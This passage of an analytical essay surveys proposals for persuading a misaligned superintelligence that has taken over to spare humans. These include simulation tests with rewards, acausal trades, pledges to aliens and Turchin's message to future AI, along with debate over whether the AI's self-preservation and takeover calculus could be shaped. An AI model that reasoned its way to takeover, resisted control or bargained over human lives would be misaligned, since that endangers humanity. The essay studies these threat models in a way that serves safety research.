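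2. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, they watch what it does.
3. The AI passes if it leaves the people free on Earth, prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them.
4. If it passes, it gets ten planets in the real universe. If it fails, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Sparing people loses it one planet if the world is real and gains it ten if it isn't. On these numbers, it should spare them if it thinks the chance of being in such a simulation is above one in eleven. Before it is smart enough to find out whether its world is real, it has to change its code so that it can't harm people on Earth. It can still go on to conquer the universe.

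Ten planets would be far too little if sparing people also delays the AI or exposes it to a rival. Matolcsi accepts this, and says the simulators should offer significantly more than the AI expects to lose. He estimates that the AI would lose at most one part in 100 million of what it could reach if it were delayed by a year, and thinks people could easily raise one part in ten million to offer it.

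We can check this using the earlier estimate that the AI gives up a ten-millionth of everything by guarding humans. Suppose the AI wants as many paperclips as possible across all possible worlds, and that humans would own as much as the AI if they had succeeded. What the AI gets in return then has to make up for its loss, after weighting each kind of world by its probability.

| Chance that humans succeed | Share of their territory they would have to pay |
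|---|---|
| 50% | 1 ten-millionth |
| 10% | 9 ten-millionths |
| 1% | 1 hundred-thousandth |
| One in a million | A tenth |
| One in 100 million | Ten times everything they have |

The simulations help persuade AIs that follow causal decision theory. Such an AI would ignore a promise from another world, but if it might be inside a simulation, its conduct could cause the reward. An AI that follows functional decision theory needs only to believe that humans would predict its choice correctly and reward it. For that AI, a million simulations with a reward of ten planets each are worth the same as one with a reward of ten million planets.

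The proposal gives a misaligned AI reason to spare humans but not to tolerate a rival, since preventing other dangerous AIs is part of the test. Matolcsi makes an exception for an AI that only wants to survive, protect its reward signal or finish a limited task. Such an AI would pass by building a successor that shares human values, with a guarantee of the original AI's safety, and then handing over power. In the simulations, its chance of survival would be 100% if it did this, 50% if it only spared people, and at most 25% if it did neither.

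Suppose handing over power in the real world would lower such an AI's chance of surviving by ten percentage points. It should still hand over power, rather than merely spare people, if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that it is in a simulation. This is one of the few arguments that could lead an AI to let a superintelligence with other goals exist, but it wouldn't persuade an AI that wants every galaxy. Matolcsi also admits that the AI might instead conquer the universe and run simulations of its own early life in which every copy survives.

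### Whether anyone would pay

Commenters doubted that humans today could bind their descendants to keep a promise. One compared it to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answered that an adult might keep a solemn childhood promise if it took only one part in 100 million of the fortune. The commenter replied that future people who could turn every planet into something they valued might mind losing even that much.

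Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations too. If humans had a 1% chance of success and ran a million simulations in the worlds where they succeeded, victorious AIs could reduce a young AI's belief that it was in a human simulation to about 1% by running about a million each. But if those simulations offered no rewards, the young AI would neither gain nor lose by sparing people in them, so its best choice would still depend on comparing the human reward with its loss in the real world. To change that choice, the victorious AIs would have to reward copies that killed people. Matolcsi thinks they would struggle to offer more than humans, some of whom would give up far more than one planet to save Earth.

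Soares has objected that trades like this require the human side's choice to depend on what the AI does. He was thinking mainly of people who offer to release an AI if it promises them part of the universe. They would have to understand its mind well enough to tell whether it would keep the promise, and he thinks anyone who could do that could build an aligned AI instead. Matolcsi's simulators avoid this problem because they are already superintelligent, or have aligned superintelligences to help them, and can watch what the AI does before they reward it.

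Soares then argued that the worlds where humans succeed might be too rare for their survivors to compensate an AI in the others. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split history into branches. We can be 20% confident that humanity will succeed even if it succeeds in far fewer than 20% of the branches that start from today, since the outcome may already be nearly fixed in a way we can't see. If success would take 75 lucky coin flips, only about one branch in 40 billion trillion succeeds. Even if the survivors in that branch gave up all their 400 billion billion stars, they couldn't compensate an AI for a single star in each of the others.

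Matolcsi and Greenblatt answered that small accidents can shift the odds by far more than one part in 40 billion trillion. For example, one researcher's life's work might lower the risk by one part in 10 billion, and a quantum event decades ago might have decided whether that researcher was born. Soares agreed that going back decades makes survival much more likely, but said the survivors in those branches would be less like us and would have many more doomed worlds to look after.

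He also expected other trades to use up the budget. A surviving civilization might remember a small group of its own that had nearly launched a dangerous AI. It could make a deal with that AI to spare people in the branches where the group succeeded, and it would know much better what that AI wanted. Other AIs might also offer the paperclip AI paperclips in return for staples, which would raise the value of its resources, so humans' friends would have to offer more. But an AI that wants staples has no reason to insist that they be made from Earth.

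Greenblatt suggested that many species could insure each other. Before knowing how good it was at alignment, each would promise to give some of its resources if it survived. In Soares's example, each survivor gives a millionth of its resources and one species in a thousand survives, so the AI on each doomed world gets about a billionth. That is a hundredth of the share needed to guard humans in the earlier example, but ten times the share needed on Christiano's lower estimates.

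Soares thought species like ours would all tend to fail together, and he compared the scheme to sharing cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumor. Greenblatt replied that people would want to join at age ten, before anyone had started smoking.

After Matolcsi proposed a bet, he and Soares continued the discussion in private. Soares had thought simulators would struggle to tell civilizations that had really existed from ones that merely could have, but he came to accept that they could watch for a nearby species about to launch a misaligned AI and use that one. But he thought they might as well reveal themselves and buy the people from the AI, so he saw the proposal as a complicated way of selling people to local aliens. Matolcsi still wanted some simulations, because they could protect people even if the AI later learned that no friendly aliens were within its reach.

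Matolcsi doesn't claim that his proposal would prevent a massacre. An AI racing to take over might use weapons of mass destruction, since it would care much less about losing a reward of a few planets than about losing the race. It might also dismiss the idea of simulators.

### Messages and pledges to aliens

Other proposals try to influence aliens now, so that an AI would have to consider their response even if it never met them. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes a message asking aliens to favor AIs that had treated their creators well. The message might also reduce an AI's gain from taking over. An AI could spread at the speed of light by sending aliens harmful code and getting them to run it. If a warning stopped this, the AI would have to send ships, which at 90% of the speed of light would reach only 73% as much space in the same time. A civilization in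 Andromeda would receive the warning about 280,000 years before the first ships arrived.

A commenter objected that few aliens would need the warning, noting that humans have had radio for only about a century and arguing that any species able to understand the message would probably soon destroy itself or grow wiser. The author agreed that any one message was very unlikely to help anyone, but thought the low cost justified sending many. Another reader worried that the message might give aliens the idea of creating an artificial mind, and that they would then outpace humans. The author also acknowledged that if humans later built an aligned AI, aliens who had received the warning might distrust it.

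*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens that don't exist yet* proposes a harsher message. Humanity would promise that if it built an aligned superintelligence, it would fight any AI it met that was misaligned with its makers. It would also fight aligned civilizations that knew of the promise but refused to make the same one. Fighting could include filling space with whatever the other AI most disliked.

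The author assumes that an AI's territory grows with the cube of its age and that rivals' chances of victory are proportional to their territory. An AI that had expanded for a billion years would then have an eight-in-nine chance of beating an AI half its age. To avoid the remaining risk, it might give up as much as a ninth of what it had by adopting some of its makers' values. If Millidge is right that attack is much harder than defense between galaxies, the danger and the concession would be much smaller.

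This pledge is a threat, so Soares's argument that advanced agents refuse to give in to threats counts against it. The author also doesn't know how to send it, since radio signals from Earth would remain legible for only a few hundred light-years. The author suggests that even an unsent pledge might be evidence that other civilizations had made the same one.

Both messages are requests for more than bare survival, but neither is a request for an AI to tolerate a rival. They could influence an AI that expects aliens to hear them and can't rule out meeting those aliens later. An unsent pledge would influence only an AI that takes human behavior as evidence of how aliens behave.

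### Turchin's message to the AI

Addressing the AI directly is much easier. In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) expects an AI that wants to improve itself to read what people have written about AI, and offers it around 40 arguments for preserving humans. He entered an earlier version, Turchin (2017), for an AI alignment prize.

Some of Turchin's arguments are practical, such as that humans might be useful to the AI. Others try to make the AI doubt whether its world is real. These build on an idea from Rolf Nelson, who promised in 2007 that if humans ever built a friendly AI, they would use it to simulate rogue AIs and switch off any that destroyed humanity. Nelson's promise is closer to a threat than Matolcsi's, which offers a reward. Turchin also warns of "philosophical landmines", hard problems that might halt an AI that had ignored his other arguments.

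His central argument is that the AI gives up very little by keeping people alive. He puts the value of their atoms at less than one part in 100 billion of what the AI could have, and says that even a small chance that people would prove useful is worth more. He also makes the point, as in the signalling argument, that the AI can't undo killing people.

Turchin leaves out the largest loss in the earlier example, the risk of a rival slipping past the guards, which made the loss from sparing people 10,000 times his figure for their atoms. Suppose each of his 40 arguments has a separate one-in-a-billion chance of saving the AI from losing everything. Together they are worth 4 parts in 100 million, less than half of what guarding people takes. If each chance is one in 100 million, they are worth four times what guarding takes. The conclusion depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well,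 and some AIs might ignore chances that small.

A reader of the 2017 version thought the message would be weak evidence, because its author obviously wanted the AI to spare people whether or not the arguments were true. Turchin answered that an AI could check some of the arguments for itself, whatever his motives, and that he would be happy if it reached them without reading the message. Someone responding to a later appeal based partly on his work worried that an AI persuaded in this way might keep people alive in conditions that made their lives not worth living.

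Turchin's message also advises a young AI to cooperate with other AIs instead of trying to destroy them and be the only one. If those AIs already exist and can fight back, this advice fits the earlier estimate that a deal is usually better than a war. But it doesn't give an AI that has already taken over a reason to let humans build a new one. Turchin also argues that a young AI could prevent the dangers humans pose without killing them.
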